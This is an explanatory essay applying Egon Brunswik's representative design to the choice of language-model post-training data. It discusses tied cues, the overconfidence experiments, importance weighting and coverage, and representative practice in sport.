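# Representative sampling of tasks as a principle for choosing post-training data

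## Brunswik's argument, and what it would mean for training data

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions, solve tasks and behave as intended, and they must choose which tasks and examples to use. Representative sampling is one principle for choosing them. Developers who follow it define the population of situations in which people will use the model, then draw the training situations from that population instead of picking them by hand.

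The principle has a precedent in experimental psychology. Egon Brunswik (1903–1955), who trained in Vienna and taught at Berkeley, argued in the 1940s and 1950s that experimenters should sample the situations they study as carefully as they sample people. His method, which he called representative design, was to draw a study's situations from a defined population, the reference class, and preserve the frequencies and correlations found there. He contrasted it with systematic design, the usual experimental method, in which the experimenter varies a few chosen variables by plan and holds the rest constant. Brunswik was concerned with what psychologists could justifiably conclude from their experiments. A related concern about language models is that narrow curation, meaning training data hand-picked around a few tasks, formats or behaviors, produces models that do well on those and badly elsewhere.

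### Tied and untied cues

Brunswik had two opposing complaints about systematic design. The first is about experiments that vary one thing at a time. His example was the Galton bar, a horizontal bar against a plain background, divided into two halves whose lengths an observer compares. Both halves are the same distance from the eye. The size of an object's image on the retina depends on the object's physical size and its distance, so when distance is fixed, image size is proportional to physical size. As Brunswik (1956) put it in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, the experimenter has artificially set the correlation between the two at 1. An observer who judges by physical length and one who judges by image length will give the same answers on every trial. Physical size and retinal size are tied cues in this setup, meaning that they always occur together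 in the chosen situations but not in the world. The results can't show which one matters, however many trials are run or observers recruited.

Brunswik's second complaint concerns the obvious repair, a factorial experiment, in which the experimenter varies several things independently by picking a few levels of each variable and running every combination equally often. He described a study of string-pulling in rats with five variables, including the length of the string and the time since feeding. Three levels of each gave 243 combinations, with one rat for each. This design forces every correlation among the five variables to zero, whatever it may be outside the laboratory, so some of the combinations may be ones that no animal or person would ever meet. Brunswik had run into this problem himself when he and a colleague, Lotte Reiter, built schematic faces for a study of first impressions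 by combining foreheads, eye spacings, mouths and noses. According to Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Brunswik and Reiter had to leave out the unrealistic faces that a full factorial design would have included. A factorial design also doesn't fully separate causes. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, report Brunswik's further point that two variables, once separated from each other, each remain tied to an indefinite number of others that the experimenter never thought to vary.

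Why should strange combinations matter, if all one wants is to find out which cue an observer uses? Brunswik's answer rests on his picture of perception, the lens model. A person wants to know some fact about the world that the senses do not deliver directly, such as how far away a tree is. Brunswik called this the distal variable. What the person does have is a spread of uncertain cues, and the response comes from combining them, much as a lens gathers scattered rays to a point. Each cue has what he called an ecological validity, by which he meant its correlation with the distal variable in the person's surroundings. Stanford Seidner, a doctoral student whose results Brunswik printed, measured some of these validities from 30 photographs of scenes in one person's daily routine. Height in the picture correlated with real distance at .41 if he counted points in the sky and at .21 if he did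 not. (The phrase "ecological validity" has since drifted to mean that an experiment resembles real life, a usage that Brunswik's former student Kenneth Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, regarded as a corruption.)

A single cue at .21 or .41 is of limited use on its own. People manage because cues are correlated, so one can replace another that is missing or unreliable. Dhami and colleagues give the example of a judge deciding on bail, who wants to use the defendant's community ties to predict whether the defendant will abscond. If the file doesn't mention those ties, the judge may use age instead, believing that the two are correlated. This works only as long as the correlation holds. An experimenter who presents every combination of age and community ties equally often removes that correlation, and may then record as poor judgment a habit that works quite well in court.

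### Sampling situations as well as people

Psychologists of Brunswik's day sampled people carefully because they wanted to draw conclusions about people in general. They also wanted to draw conclusions about situations in general, but did not sample those with comparable care. Brunswik called this a double standard. He found it most clearly in research on whether people can judge intelligence or character from appearance, which used many judges but few people to be judged. One investigator showed films of 15 male students to 323 judges, and another team had 274 judges assess 12 children. In the most extreme case, from a newspaper report, a crowd tried to tell a railroad president from a criminal as the two sat side by side on a stage.

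With 274 judges, we can say fairly precisely how people respond to those 12 children, but hardly anything about how well people read children in general. Brunswik therefore wanted two standard errors for every result, one for the sample of people and one for the sample of situations. He suspected that the sample of situations mattered more, because he thought situations probably vary more than people do.

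The neglect had practical consequences. During the Second World War, examiners tested recruits' depth perception by having them line up rods in an apparatus that removed nearly every cue to depth except the difference between the two eyes' views. The scores had no appreciable correlation with how flyers performed when judging depth to land a plane. Brunswik thought nobody should have expected one, since the apparatus had almost no depth cues in common with a landing.

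Brunswik gave his own demonstration in 1944. For four weeks, a recorder accompanied a graduate student in psychology through her ordinary day, on campus, in the street and at home, and asked her to stop at irregular moments. Each time, she named the length or extent that stood out most in her view (a window on the second floor, in one retelling) and estimated its physical size, its distance and the size of its image. The recorder then measured them. Brunswik reports 174 situations in his book, while Dhami and colleagues say there were 180. He analyzed the 93 in which the extent lay at right angles to her line of sight.

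The largest of these was about 100,000 times the smallest. Physical size and image size, which correlate at exactly 1 on the Galton bar, correlated at .70 across the 93 situations and at only .14 among the 59 objects longer than ten centimeters (all on logarithmic scales). The student's surroundings had therefore separated the two cues without an experimenter's intervention. She was responding to the objects rather than their images, since her estimates of physical size correlated with the measurements at about .99, while her estimates of image size followed the true image much less closely, even when she tried to see as a painter would. Brunswik then used the same records to check two standard laboratory findings. The illusion that a vertical line looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length did not appear, though he had only 25 vertical extents to go on. Weber's law, by which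 errors grow in proportion to the size of the thing judged, did hold.

One student and one recorder cannot support conclusions about people in general, and Brunswik admitted that the study took an almost inordinate amount of work. He also conceded that he had never defined his reference class precisely, and his critics pressed him on this. Still, the study illustrates an advantage that hand-picked situations lack. Brunswik argued that sampling reveals the "occasional major failures" of normally trustworthy cues as well as their successes, in roughly their true proportion (reprinted in Brunswik Society, 2022).

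Brunswik preferred to achieve representativeness by sampling situations at random. He also allowed canvassing, in which the researcher chooses situations to cover the main kinds without drawing them at random, roughly as a pollster fills quotas, but he thought this gave only primitive coverage. He recognized that studying every situation in the population would seldom be feasible. Elsewhere he wrote that anyone who wants to generalize about how much different factors contribute should make "at least the range, but better also the distribution" of their values representative. For training data, matching the range is a very different requirement from matching the distribution.

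### How developers choose post-training data

Post-training mostly takes two forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with example responses and trains the model to imitate those responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Each RL task needs an environment, which consists of starting conditions, available actions and a way to score the result. For a programming task, this might be a copy of some software with a bug, permission to edit files and run commands, and tests that the repaired program must pass. Developers also use behavioral examples, in either SFT or RL, to shape conduct more than skill. These include refusing to help with a weapon, admitting a mistake, and asking before deleting somebody's files.

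The developer's research teams make most of the choices about training data. Contractors and specialist companies write prompts and build environments to order, and other models generate a good deal of material under instruction. Some prompts come from records of real use, but otherwise the teams select data for convenience or for a particular purpose. Mathematics and programming suit RL because a computer can check the answers. When a model scores poorly on a benchmark (a standard test set), developers create a dataset aimed at that weakness, and a team responsible for one behavior writes a dataset about that behavior. These reasons are sensible, but none amounts to sampling from a defined population, and together they can easily create unintended correlations between cues.

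Suppose that every medical question in a set of SFT examples comes from a worried layperson, and every example answer advises seeing a doctor. The medical topic and the lay questioner are then tied cues. A model could fit these examples perfectly by giving the advice whenever the topic is medical, or by giving it only when the questioner seems to need it. If a nurse on a ward asks about a dose, a model following the first rule will advise seeing a doctor, while one following the second will not.

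### The argument restated for training

Brunswik did not apply his method to training language models, and neither do the later accounts of it by Hammond, by Dhami and colleagues, and by Hoffrage and Hertwig. The argument below is a reconstruction, and its steps are worth checking separately.

1. People will use the model in some population of situations, each with a frequency, and with features that go together to a greater or lesser degree. This is the deployment distribution.
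2. The developer wants good behavior across that population and not only on the training tasks.
3. Hand-picking produces a training distribution that differs from it. Some kinds of situation are missing, and some features always occur together that come apart in use.
4. Where two features always occur together in training, a rule that relies on one fits the data as well as a rule that relies on the other, so the data do not settle which rule the model acquires.
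5. When the features come apart in use, the two rules lead to different behavior, and some of it will be bad.
6. Sampling training situations from the deployment distribution brings back the missing kinds and the natural correlations, and so favors the right rule.

The first two steps are close to definitions, although a developer who has not yet released a model has no records of its use, and uses change after release. The third is an empirical question about each dataset. The fourth is logically sound, but a model may still learn the right rule when the data don't show which rule is right. Pretraining has already given the model many associations, presumably including that nurses know about doses, and the learning procedure favors some rules over others.

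The last step is the most doubtful. To separate two features, a developer needs training situations in which they don't vary together, but those situations need not be natural. A factorial design would supply them. Brunswik's complaint about tied cues therefore applies to training almost unchanged, while his complaint about untied cues applies only in part and for some purposes reverses. Odd combinations that would mislead someone studying a finished perceiver may be exactly what a learner needs to stop relying on the wrong feature. However, a model trained without any of the natural correlations has less reason to use one cue as a stand-in for another, as the judge did in the bail example. Developers would have to test how much this matters in practice.

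### Loss, proportions and coverage

Some notation makes it easier to say what sampling can and cannot fix. Let $q(x)$ be the share of situation $x$ in use and $p(x)$ its share in training. Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's loss in that situation, a number that is high when the model does badly. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a success, and the average loss is just the error rate. Developers care about the average under $q$:

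$$E_q[\ell] = \sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x)$$

Ordinary training pushes down the average under $p$. The two can differ a great deal, but multiplying and dividing each term by $p(x)$ links them:

$$E_q[\ell] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x) = E_p\!\left[\frac{q}{p}\,\ell\right]$$

A developer with data in the wrong proportions can recover the right average by weighting each situation by $q/p$. This weight is below one for situations that are too common in the data and above one for those that are too rare. The same weights work for both training and measurement.

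The identity holds only if $p(x)$ is above zero wherever $q(x)$ is. If a kind of situation occurs in use but never in the data, computing its weight would require dividing by zero, and no finite weight on the other situations can make up for its absence. The weighted average then omits the sum of $q(x)\,\ell(x)$ over all situations with $p(x) = 0$.

Take a model whose use is 90% chat and 10% tool use, where tool use means that the model runs commands, edits files or operates other software. It makes errors in 2% of chats and in 30% of tool-use tasks. Its true error rate is

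$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 1.8\% + 3.0\% = 4.8\%.$$

A developer who tests only on chat measures an error rate of 2%. Knowing that chat makes up 90% of use does not fix the estimate, because chat errors contribute only 1.8 points to the overall rate. The other 3.0 points, well over half of all errors, come from tool use, which the test did not cover. Based on the chat results alone, the true rate could be anything from 1.8%, if tool use never failed, to 11.8%, if it always did.

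Now let the developer *train* only on chat. The training loss contains no term for tool use, so nothing in the procedure pushes the 30% down. Nothing holds it at 30% either. Good habits from chat may carry over, or the rate may get worse as chat improves. The objective leaves it unconstrained, and only a test that includes tool use will reveal what happened. (Anthropic described a case of roughly this shape in a real model, with safety training that covered chat and not tool use.)

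Several remedies are easy to confuse. Matching proportions means training on 90% chat and 10% tool use. Coverage requires only that tool use appear in training, in any proportion, which is roughly Brunswik's minimum demand about range. Oversampling means giving tool use more than its natural share, say half of the training data. On a test set split evenly between the two, the raw error rate would be 16%, which doesn't match any user's experience of the model. Weighting chat by 1.8 and tool use by 0.2 restores their natural shares and gives an error rate of 4.8%.

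Coverage is the first requirement, because the identity fails without it. In practice, coverage barely above zero is not enough. Suppose a test set of 1,000 situations contains ten of tool use, and each is weighted to count ten times. The weights are well defined, but an error rate of 30% estimated from ten cases has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The correction is right on average, but this imprecision makes any single estimate nearly useless.

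Matching proportions does not guarantee coverage either. If some dangerous kind of request makes up one in 100,000 uses, a random sample of 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of containing no instance of it. A developer who cares about that request has to oversample it, by searching for examples or writing them. The case for oversampling is even stronger when some errors are worse than others, as deleting a database is worse than writing a clumsy paragraph.

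Once every kind of situation is well covered, how much the exact proportions matter depends on whether the model has to sacrifice performance on some of them. If a single model can do as well as possible on both chat and tool use, and training runs long enough, the proportions make little difference to the final model. If improving on one makes the model worse at the other, or if training stops early, the proportions determine which users get the worse performance, so there is a clear reason to match them to how the model is used.

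Representative sampling concerns which situations to include, not the quality of the example answers or of the scoring in RL. A model trained on random prompts from real users, paired with careless answers, will learn to be careless in the situations users bring to it. In RL, the developer also controls only where a task starts. The situation a model faces at its twentieth step depends on its first nineteen, so sampling tasks well does not by itself determine the distribution of situations within them.

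### From measuring behavior to producing it

The reconstruction is weakest where it moves from observation to training. Hammond states the rule behind representative design as a rule of inference, that one may generalize from observations only to the kinds of circumstances one has sampled. Brunswik's student could already judge the size of a window before anyone stopped her on campus, so the sampling affected what he could conclude about her but not her ability. Training situations change the model itself, so choosing them badly produces a different model rather than just a wrong measurement of the same one, as a badly chosen test would.

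We therefore can't use Hammond's rule to predict whether a model trained on one set of situations will behave well in others. Learners sometimes generalize beyond their examples, and a developer who trains on a narrow set of situations and then tests on a broad, representative one makes no error of inference. Brunswik's argument applies directly to testing language models, but applying it to training also requires a claim about how learning works.

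Brunswik held that people weigh cues well because they have learned from experience of their surroundings how far each one can be trusted. Someone raised in surroundings with different correlations would weigh the cues differently. Applied to training, this suggests that a model will weigh cues in the way that suits deployment if each cue is as valid in training as in deployment.

He also reported a small piece of evidence from two perception studies by Holaday and Eissler in the early 1930s. In most sessions, the near object stayed on one side of the scene and the far object on the other. In a few sessions, the observers looked through a camera that swapped the sides, and they largely lost their ability to allow for distance or tilt. On a scale where 1 means judging an object's true size and 0 means going by its image, the average for size was .03, and the corresponding average for shape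 was below zero. Looking through a camera removes some real information about depth, but people judge size fairly well in ordinary photographs. Brunswik therefore concluded that the observers had learned to use left and right as a cue to distance, a link the experimenters had created unintentionally.

This is the mechanism of steps 4 and 5, occurring by accident in people. The evidence is thin and indirect, and the learning was weak. When Eissler replaced the tilted figures that observers had grown used to with an upright one, they saw it as tilted by only two or three degrees, although the earlier figures had been turned by 30 to 75 degrees, and even this effect faded quickly. These observers had a lifetime of other experience to rely on, in which left and right are unrelated to distance.

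## The overconfidence experiments: what representative sampling changed, and the objections to it

Brunswik argued that hand-picked situations mislead researchers, but he had no experiment that compared them with sampled ones. Psychologists ran the best-known comparison in the 1990s, in research on overconfidence. In a typical study, people answer questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Atlanta or Baltimore?" and say how sure they are of each answer, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. When people say they are 100% sure, they are right about 80% of the time, and when they say 90%, they are right about 75% of the time. Researchers measure overconfidence as mean confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. Overconfidence persisted when experimenters offered rewards, clarified the instructions or warned people about it, and many psychologists took it as evidence that human reasoning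 is faulty.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, put the blame on the questions instead.

### How a choice of questions creates a bias

On this account, someone who doesn't know the populations of two cities looks for a cue that distinguishes them. A German might recall that one city has a soccer team in the top national league and the other does not. In West Germany at the time, the city with the team was the larger one in 91% of such pairs. Someone who has learned this pattern from experience will choose the city with the team and report about 90% confidence. The first usable cue determines both the answer and the confidence, so the confidence will be accurate if the cue is right as often in the questions as it is in the world.

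Dhami and colleagues illustrate the problem with an airport cue for judging which of two cities is larger. Atlanta has one of the world's 50 busiest airports and Baltimore doesn't. Among the 50 largest American cities, choosing the city with such an airport gives the right answer 60% of the time, so a well-adjusted person who relies on this cue alone will report 60% confidence. If an experimenter draws 100 of these pairs at random, about 60 of the answers will be right and the person won't appear overconfident. But Baltimore was the larger city, and that surprise makes the pair an attractive quiz question. If the experimenter includes so many surprises of this kind that the cue is right in only 45 of 100 pairs, the same person, with the same knowledge, will still report 60% confidence and appear overconfident by 15 points. An experimenter who favored pairs where the cue works would make the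 same person look underconfident.

People who write general-knowledge tests like questions with surprising answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of asking whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong. Test writers wouldn't ask the same question about Berlin and Rome, because the answer is obvious.

For their first experiment, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked about every pair, which made 300 questions. They also used 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered both sets. On the general-knowledge questions, the students were right 52.9% of the time with a mean confidence of 66.7%, the usual overconfidence. On the city questions, they were right 71.7% of the time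 with a mean confidence of 70.8%, so the overconfidence had disappeared.

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly, and here the pattern reversed. Their estimates were off by only about one question on the general-knowledge set, but were about nine too low on the city set. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this as well, reasoning that people judge a single answer by what they know about cities, but judge a total score by what they remember of earlier quizzes, which had included many misleading questions.

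This second result is closer to the problem of training data than the first. The students had apparently formed their expectations on selected questions, and those expectations were wrong for representative ones. This explanation is an inference, because the experimenters didn't control which quizzes the students had taken before. They also assumed, but did not test, that someone who has seen a representative sample of cities will judge cues more accurately than someone who has seen a skewed one.

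### Were the random questions just easier?

The experimenters chose the two sets differently, but one set was also about cities and the other about general knowledge, and the city questions were much easier. Psychologists already knew that overconfidence is larger on hard questions and often turns into underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard–easy effect. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that the difference in difficulty could explain the whole result.

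Critics asked people to compare American states on population, voting rate and level of education. People were right 68%, 51% and 49% of the time, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy. Brenner and colleagues (1996) and Budescu and colleagues (1997) also reported overconfidence on difficult questions. In a 1997 commentary, Gideon Keren concluded that enough studies had shown the effect "even when items were carefully sampled in a random manner." This summary of the critics' case comes from *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* by Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), who disagreed with the critics. To test the dispute, they gathered 130 data sets on two-choice general-knowledge questions. They counted a set of questions as representative only if the researchers had defined a population and sampled from it at random.

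| Question sets | Number of data sets | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All selected | 95 | 64% | 9 points |
| All representative | 35 | 72% | 1 point |
| Hard selected | 29 | 65% | 10 points |
| Hard representative | 12 | 65% | 5 points |

Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds of question, but people were right less often when a researcher had picked the questions. The last two rows address Griffin and Tversky's objection. For these, Juslin and colleagues compared only sets that were matched for difficulty and on which people scored below 70%. How the questions were selected still made a difference, which difficulty cannot explain. But people were still overconfident by five points on the hard representative sets, so random sampling did not remove the effect everywhere.

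Juslin and colleagues think much of what remains is an artifact of the measure. Someone who is only guessing should report 50%, the lowest confidence the scale allows, so any error in using the scale can only raise the answer. The percentage correct is also used twice, to measure how hard a set is and to calculate overconfidence. If a set contains unusually many trick questions, the lower score makes the set look harder and raises overconfidence by the same amount. When they corrected for both problems in the representative data from their own laboratory, the hard–easy effect shrank by about two thirds, and the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, later derived the conditions for the effect mathematically and concluded that judges of all types show it in almost all cases. If so, the effect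 is weak evidence about whether a particular judge is biased. Merkle also agrees that an excess of trick questions can produce the effect by raising confidence relative to accuracy.

These arguments weaken the contrary studies, since people scored at about chance on two of Griffin and Tversky's three topics, and at that level the measure can show almost nothing but overconfidence. The arguments don't show that the remaining five points are entirely an artifact. The reviewers were also a party to the dispute, and about half of the representative data sets were their own. Still, they could find no study with representative questions, a score above 75% and significant overconfidence, although a real bias would have been easiest to recognize under those conditions.

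The experiments with randomly sampled city pairs measured only one kind of confidence, so they don't settle whether people think too highly of themselves in general. Other kinds follow different patterns. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* recounts that people tend to underestimate their own scores on easy tasks but overestimate how they compare with other people, and do the opposite on hard tasks.

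### Hindsight, and how people weigh cues

Anders Winman, one of the three reviewers, had already tried representative sampling as a remedy for hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after learning an answer that one would have known it. He told people, for instance, that life expectancy is higher in Bulgaria than in Egypt, and asked which country they would have chosen. The bias appeared on 42% of the items when the questions were selected, compared with 29% when he drew the countries at random. Fourteen of 20 participants were more accurate in hindsight than in foresight on the selected set, but only three of 20 were on the representative set. In a larger experiment, with up to 300 questions per person, the bias disappeared when the same people answered both before and after learning the answers. Dhami and colleagues find this striking because most other attempts to remove hindsight bias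 had failed.

The evidence on how people weigh cues is much less consistent than the evidence on how accurate their judgments are. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that inferred people's judgment policies, meaning which cues they use and how heavily, from both representative and unrepresentative cases. Six reported differences between the policies inferred from the two kinds of cases, and three did not.

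Even some of the differences are hard to interpret. Seven livestock experts judged 64 invented pigs, built by systematically combining 11 features, and later judged eight pigs from photographs. Their judgments appeared to depend on nine to 11 features for the invented pigs and fewer than three for the photographed ones. Experts may need few cues when the natural correlations are intact, or eight pigs may be too few to reveal the influence of 11 features. A study of shopping centers found the reverse, with ten significant cues for real centers and four for invented ones, yet the resulting models predicted new people's ratings equally well. In another study, business students weighed two features of cars differently under the two designs, and again both models predicted their choices equally well.

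In visual perception, James Cutting and his colleagues found little or no difference between representative and selected stimuli. Dhami and colleagues suggest that Brunswik's view of errors may explain the contrast. He thought people make many small errors in perception and a few large ones in reasoning. If so, a researcher who picks reasoning problems by hand can easily end up with a set that produces many large errors, but has less opportunity to do so with perception tasks. The case for representative sampling is therefore strong where researchers can select the problems on which an otherwise useful cue fails, but much weaker as a claim that every result depends on how researchers choose their stimuli.

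### Can anyone sample situations?

Many psychologists thought the method was impossible to carry out. Brunswik conceded that it was a "formidable task in practice" that would ideally need large group projects. Hammond replied that technology was removing the difficulty. Researchers who study weather forecasters, for example, can replay recordings of the radar displays that forecasters use. Dhami and colleagues add that researchers can use records instead of an observer with a notebook. To find out what information people need to remember, John Anderson and Lael Schooler used transcripts of children's speech, two years of front-page headlines and three years of Anderson's own email. Medical researchers have also taken up the method. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* describes drawing case descriptions from the situations of interest to test how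 well laypeople and symptom-checking apps judge what care a person needs.

Hammond had proposed another solution in 1966, which he called formal situational sampling. The researcher measures the formal properties of real situations and constructs artificial cases that share them. These properties are the number of cues, how often each cue takes each value, how the cues correlate with each other, and how well each predicts the outcome. Hammond and colleagues used this method in a study of 21 highway engineers who judged the safety of 40 roads. They described each road by ten cues, such as lane width, taking eight from highway department records and measuring the other two from videotapes. They could then present the same roads as film, bar graphs or formulas and see how the presentation affected the engineers' thinking.

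Few researchers went to that trouble. Dhami and colleagues examined 74 studies in Brunswik's tradition, by researchers who mostly said they were committed to representative design. In 42 of the studies the researchers invented their cases, and 33 of those used the factorial design that Brunswik had criticized. Only three combined the cues in a representative way. Researchers outside the tradition did so slightly more often, in seven studies out of 56. One reason it was rare is that multiple regression, the usual method of analysis, works best with a few uncorrelated cues. The other 32 studies in Brunswik's tradition used real cases and did better, though more than a third of them didn't explain how the researchers had chosen the cases.

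The practical objection is weaker for training data when a developer has records of real use, but a recorded request does not include the working software and scoring procedure that an RL environment needs. The equivalent of formal sampling would be to generate artificial tasks with the same lengths, tools and correlations as real ones. This has the same weakness as in psychology, because the developer has to know which properties matter and will lose any that nobody thought to measure.

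### Which population?

Even if sampling is easy, one still has to decide what to sample from, and Hoffrage and Hertwig show that this decision can bring the overconfidence effect back. They admit that the team behind the German city experiment, which included Hoffrage, had not noticed this problem at the time.

They had set the minimum at 100,000 inhabitants, an arbitrary round number. Among those 65 cities, the soccer cue gives the right answer about 90% of the time. Among the 16 cities with more than 300,000 inhabitants, it is right only 65% of the time, because most of them are large enough to have a team, so the cue is less useful for telling which is larger. A person who learned the cue from the longer list and reports 90% confidence would be 25 percentage points too confident on the shorter one, even if the experimenter drew every question at random.

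Hoffrage tested a version of this with Austrian students and American cities. Ten students answered questions about cities drawn at random from those with more than 200,000 inhabitants. They were right 72.3% of the time with a mean confidence of 70.7%, so they were slightly underconfident. Another ten answered questions about cities drawn at random from those with more than 400,000. Their mean confidence was higher, at 73.6%, but they were right only 61.5% of the time. That is 12.1 points of overconfidence, nearly as much as the trick questions had produced in Konstanz. The second group felt surer because they recognized more of the cities, but recognizing a city was a poorer guide to its size in this set. The groups were small, but the same gap appeared in other groups for which Hoffrage controlled how often recognition could help.

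Random sampling removes overconfidence only if the questions come from the population in which people learned their cues, and an experimenter can't easily know which one that was. Hoffrage and Hertwig say they have no general solution. Any sample representative of one class will be biased relative to a larger or smaller one. Insurers face the same problem when they estimate a person's chance of dying within ten years, because the answer depends on whether they group the person by age, profession, health or something else.

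They do offer some practical measures. A researcher can choose a class that is small and complete, such as all African states, or use newspapers and other records to estimate how often people come across each item. A researcher can also follow Brunswik's method of stopping a student during her day and take the items from her surroundings at that moment. Another option is to build an artificial world and control everything that participants learn about it.

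The last of these resembles the position of a developer, who knows what went into post-training but is uncertain about how the model will be used. A training set can be representative of last month's subscribers but badly biased relative to next year's, or to businesses that run the model inside their own software, so "representative of real use" has no definite meaning until someone specifies whose use and when.

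### Should a sample be representative at all?

Mats Björkman, a Swedish psychologist, accepted in 1969 that experiments should reflect the outside world but thought representativeness was the wrong standard. He wanted samples "biased towards those aspects which are considered important" for people's adaptation to the real world. Dhami and colleagues reply only that proposals like this dilute the idea. A better reply is that Brunswik wanted to measure how well people manage in their surroundings, and a sample that favors important situations gives a wrong measurement of that unless the researcher corrects for the bias.

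That reply doesn't apply to training, because nobody uses a training set to estimate an average. Applied to training data, Björkman's objection becomes the argument for oversampling, and it is more persuasive there than it was in psychology. But the developer then has to decide which situations are important, and can omit some that a random sample would have included.

Ernest Hilgard objected in 1955 that representative designs are "no more foolproof than the other types of systematic design." Brunswik published a reply that Dhami and colleagues consider insufficient, and he died that July before he could develop it. Hilgard had a point, because a random sample keeps cues correlated and the researcher has to separate them statistically afterward, which may not work.

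An experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage shows how representative sampling can fail. They asked people to pick the most profitable of four companies from six pieces of information, to find out which of eight strategies people used. They first drew 30 groups of companies at random from a population of 70 real ones. This representative sample was almost useless for telling the strategies apart, because any two strategies led to the same choice 92% of the time on average, and each correctly predicted between 79% and 83% of people's choices. Rieskamp and Hoffrage then picked 30 groups on which the strategies disagreed, and the strategies' accuracy ranged from 33% to 66%. They could now see that people tended to switch to a simpler strategy under time pressure. But if they had used only the second set, they would have concluded that the strategies predict about half of people's choices,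 when they predict about 81% on randomly drawn groups. Dhami and colleagues therefore treat the two designs as complementary.

Applied to training, Hilgard's objection is that natural tasks may not distinguish a good rule from a bad one. If the two rules lead to the same behavior on 92% of real tasks, they earn the same reward on most of a representative training set, and only the other 8% favors the good rule. A developer who can identify those tasks has good reason to add more of them.

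### Experiments that only test theories

Some experimenters reject the demand for representative sampling. They want to know whether a theory's prediction holds under the conditions the theory specifies, and do not aim to generalize beyond the laboratory. The psychologist Douglas Mook, whom Dhami and colleagues list among Brunswik's critics, is closely associated with this defense. Hammond found it the hardest objection to answer and thought the two sides had reached an impasse. He asked only that authors and editors be open about which position they take, because psychologists generalized anyway, the double standard Brunswik had complained about.

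*The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) takes the reply further, arguing that a test in an abstract setting can only support conclusions about abstract settings, which may have nothing to do with the circumstances people in an economy face. This seems too strong. Dhami and colleagues describe a legitimate alternative, in which a researcher uses artificial conditions to identify causes, then checks whether the resulting model predicts behavior in the setting of interest. Sometimes artificial conditions are unavoidable. Biologists studying how an animal's daily rhythm works had to remove the animal from ordinary day and night, because the internal rhythm normally matches the cycle of daylight. But the alternative depends on the final check, which overconfidence researchers had not made before drawing conclusions about human rationality in general.

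A developer can defend training on artificial puzzles in the same way, by saying that the aim is to build a general skill, not to imitate real use. This defense is reasonable, but it assumes that the skill carries over to real use. The developer has to test that assumption on situations like those in which people will use the model.

### Sampling beyond the natural environment

The argument resumed in 2024, in an exchange over integrative experiment design, a proposal by Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues. They think behavioral scientists run experiments one at a time, under conditions so different that nobody can combine the results. They propose that researchers list all the dimensions along which experiments on a topic could differ, sample many points from this space of possible experiments, and then judge theories by how well they predict the results at points not yet tried.

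Holleman, Dhami, Hooge and Hessels replied in a commentary that Brunswik had offered a solution some 70 years earlier. They also warned that sampling from such a space may select combinations of people and conditions that never occur. In *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024), Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues acknowledged that they had built on Brunswik and agreed that researchers who want to generalize to people's current surroundings should sample from those surroundings. They gave two reasons for sampling beyond them. First, surroundings change. An experimental online music market from 2006 may resemble today's streaming services more closely than it resembled the world in which the researchers built it. Second, people can change their surroundings on purpose. A company that wants to redesign a social network needs to know what would happen under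 conditions that don't exist yet.

Almaatouq and colleagues also claimed that their method answers the reference-class problem, since it requires researchers to define the space of possible experiments explicitly. Other commentators asked where the dimensions of that space would come from, and worried that researchers would overlook those that don't fit their own theories. Almaatouq and colleagues conceded that constructing the space is an unsolved problem, but proposed revising it in light of results. If two experiments at the same point give systematically different results, a dimension is missing and researchers should look for it. If varying a dimension makes no difference, they can drop it. The choice of population can then be corrected, which improves on a fixed cutoff such as 100,000 inhabitants, but this procedure doesn't establish how often each kind of situation occurs.

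For training data, their argument favors covering a wide range of tasks over matching the proportions of present use. A developer whose users will bring new kinds of task next year has reason to train on situations that no one has encountered yet, and even a careful sample of present use cannot contain them.

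## Human practice: must training resemble the real task?

Brunswik sampled situations to measure what people could already do. Sport scientists have studied the separate question of whether such sampling helps people learn, because coaches have to decide how closely a drill should resemble a match.

### Keeping the information of the game

In *Representative Learning Design and Functionality of Research and Practice in Sport*, Pinder, Davids and colleagues (2011) proposed extending Brunswik's method from experiments to coaching, and called this representative learning design. A coach who follows it works out what information athletes act on in competition, then designs practice that keeps this information and lets them act on it. Pinder and colleagues describe two properties of good practice. Functionality means that athletes can succeed in practice by relying on information comparable to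 what a game provides. Action fidelity, a term from research on flight simulators, means that athletes move and decide in practice as they would in a game.

Their main example is the ball machine that many cricketers practice against. A batter facing a human bowler can watch the bowler's movements before the ball leaves the hand, which isn't possible with a machine. When Pinder and two colleagues compared the two in 2009, batters started moving later against the machine and timed their strokes differently. Another team found that soccer goalkeepers looked and moved differently when trying to stop a real penalty kick than when watching one on video and responding with words or a simulated movement.

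These comparisons show that athletes behave differently in the two settings. Only a training experiment could show whether batters who train on a machine become worse at facing bowlers. *Exploring the Influence of Practice Design on the Development of Tennis Players* (Krause, 2019) reported that nobody had tested whether more representative practice produces better learning over a longer period.

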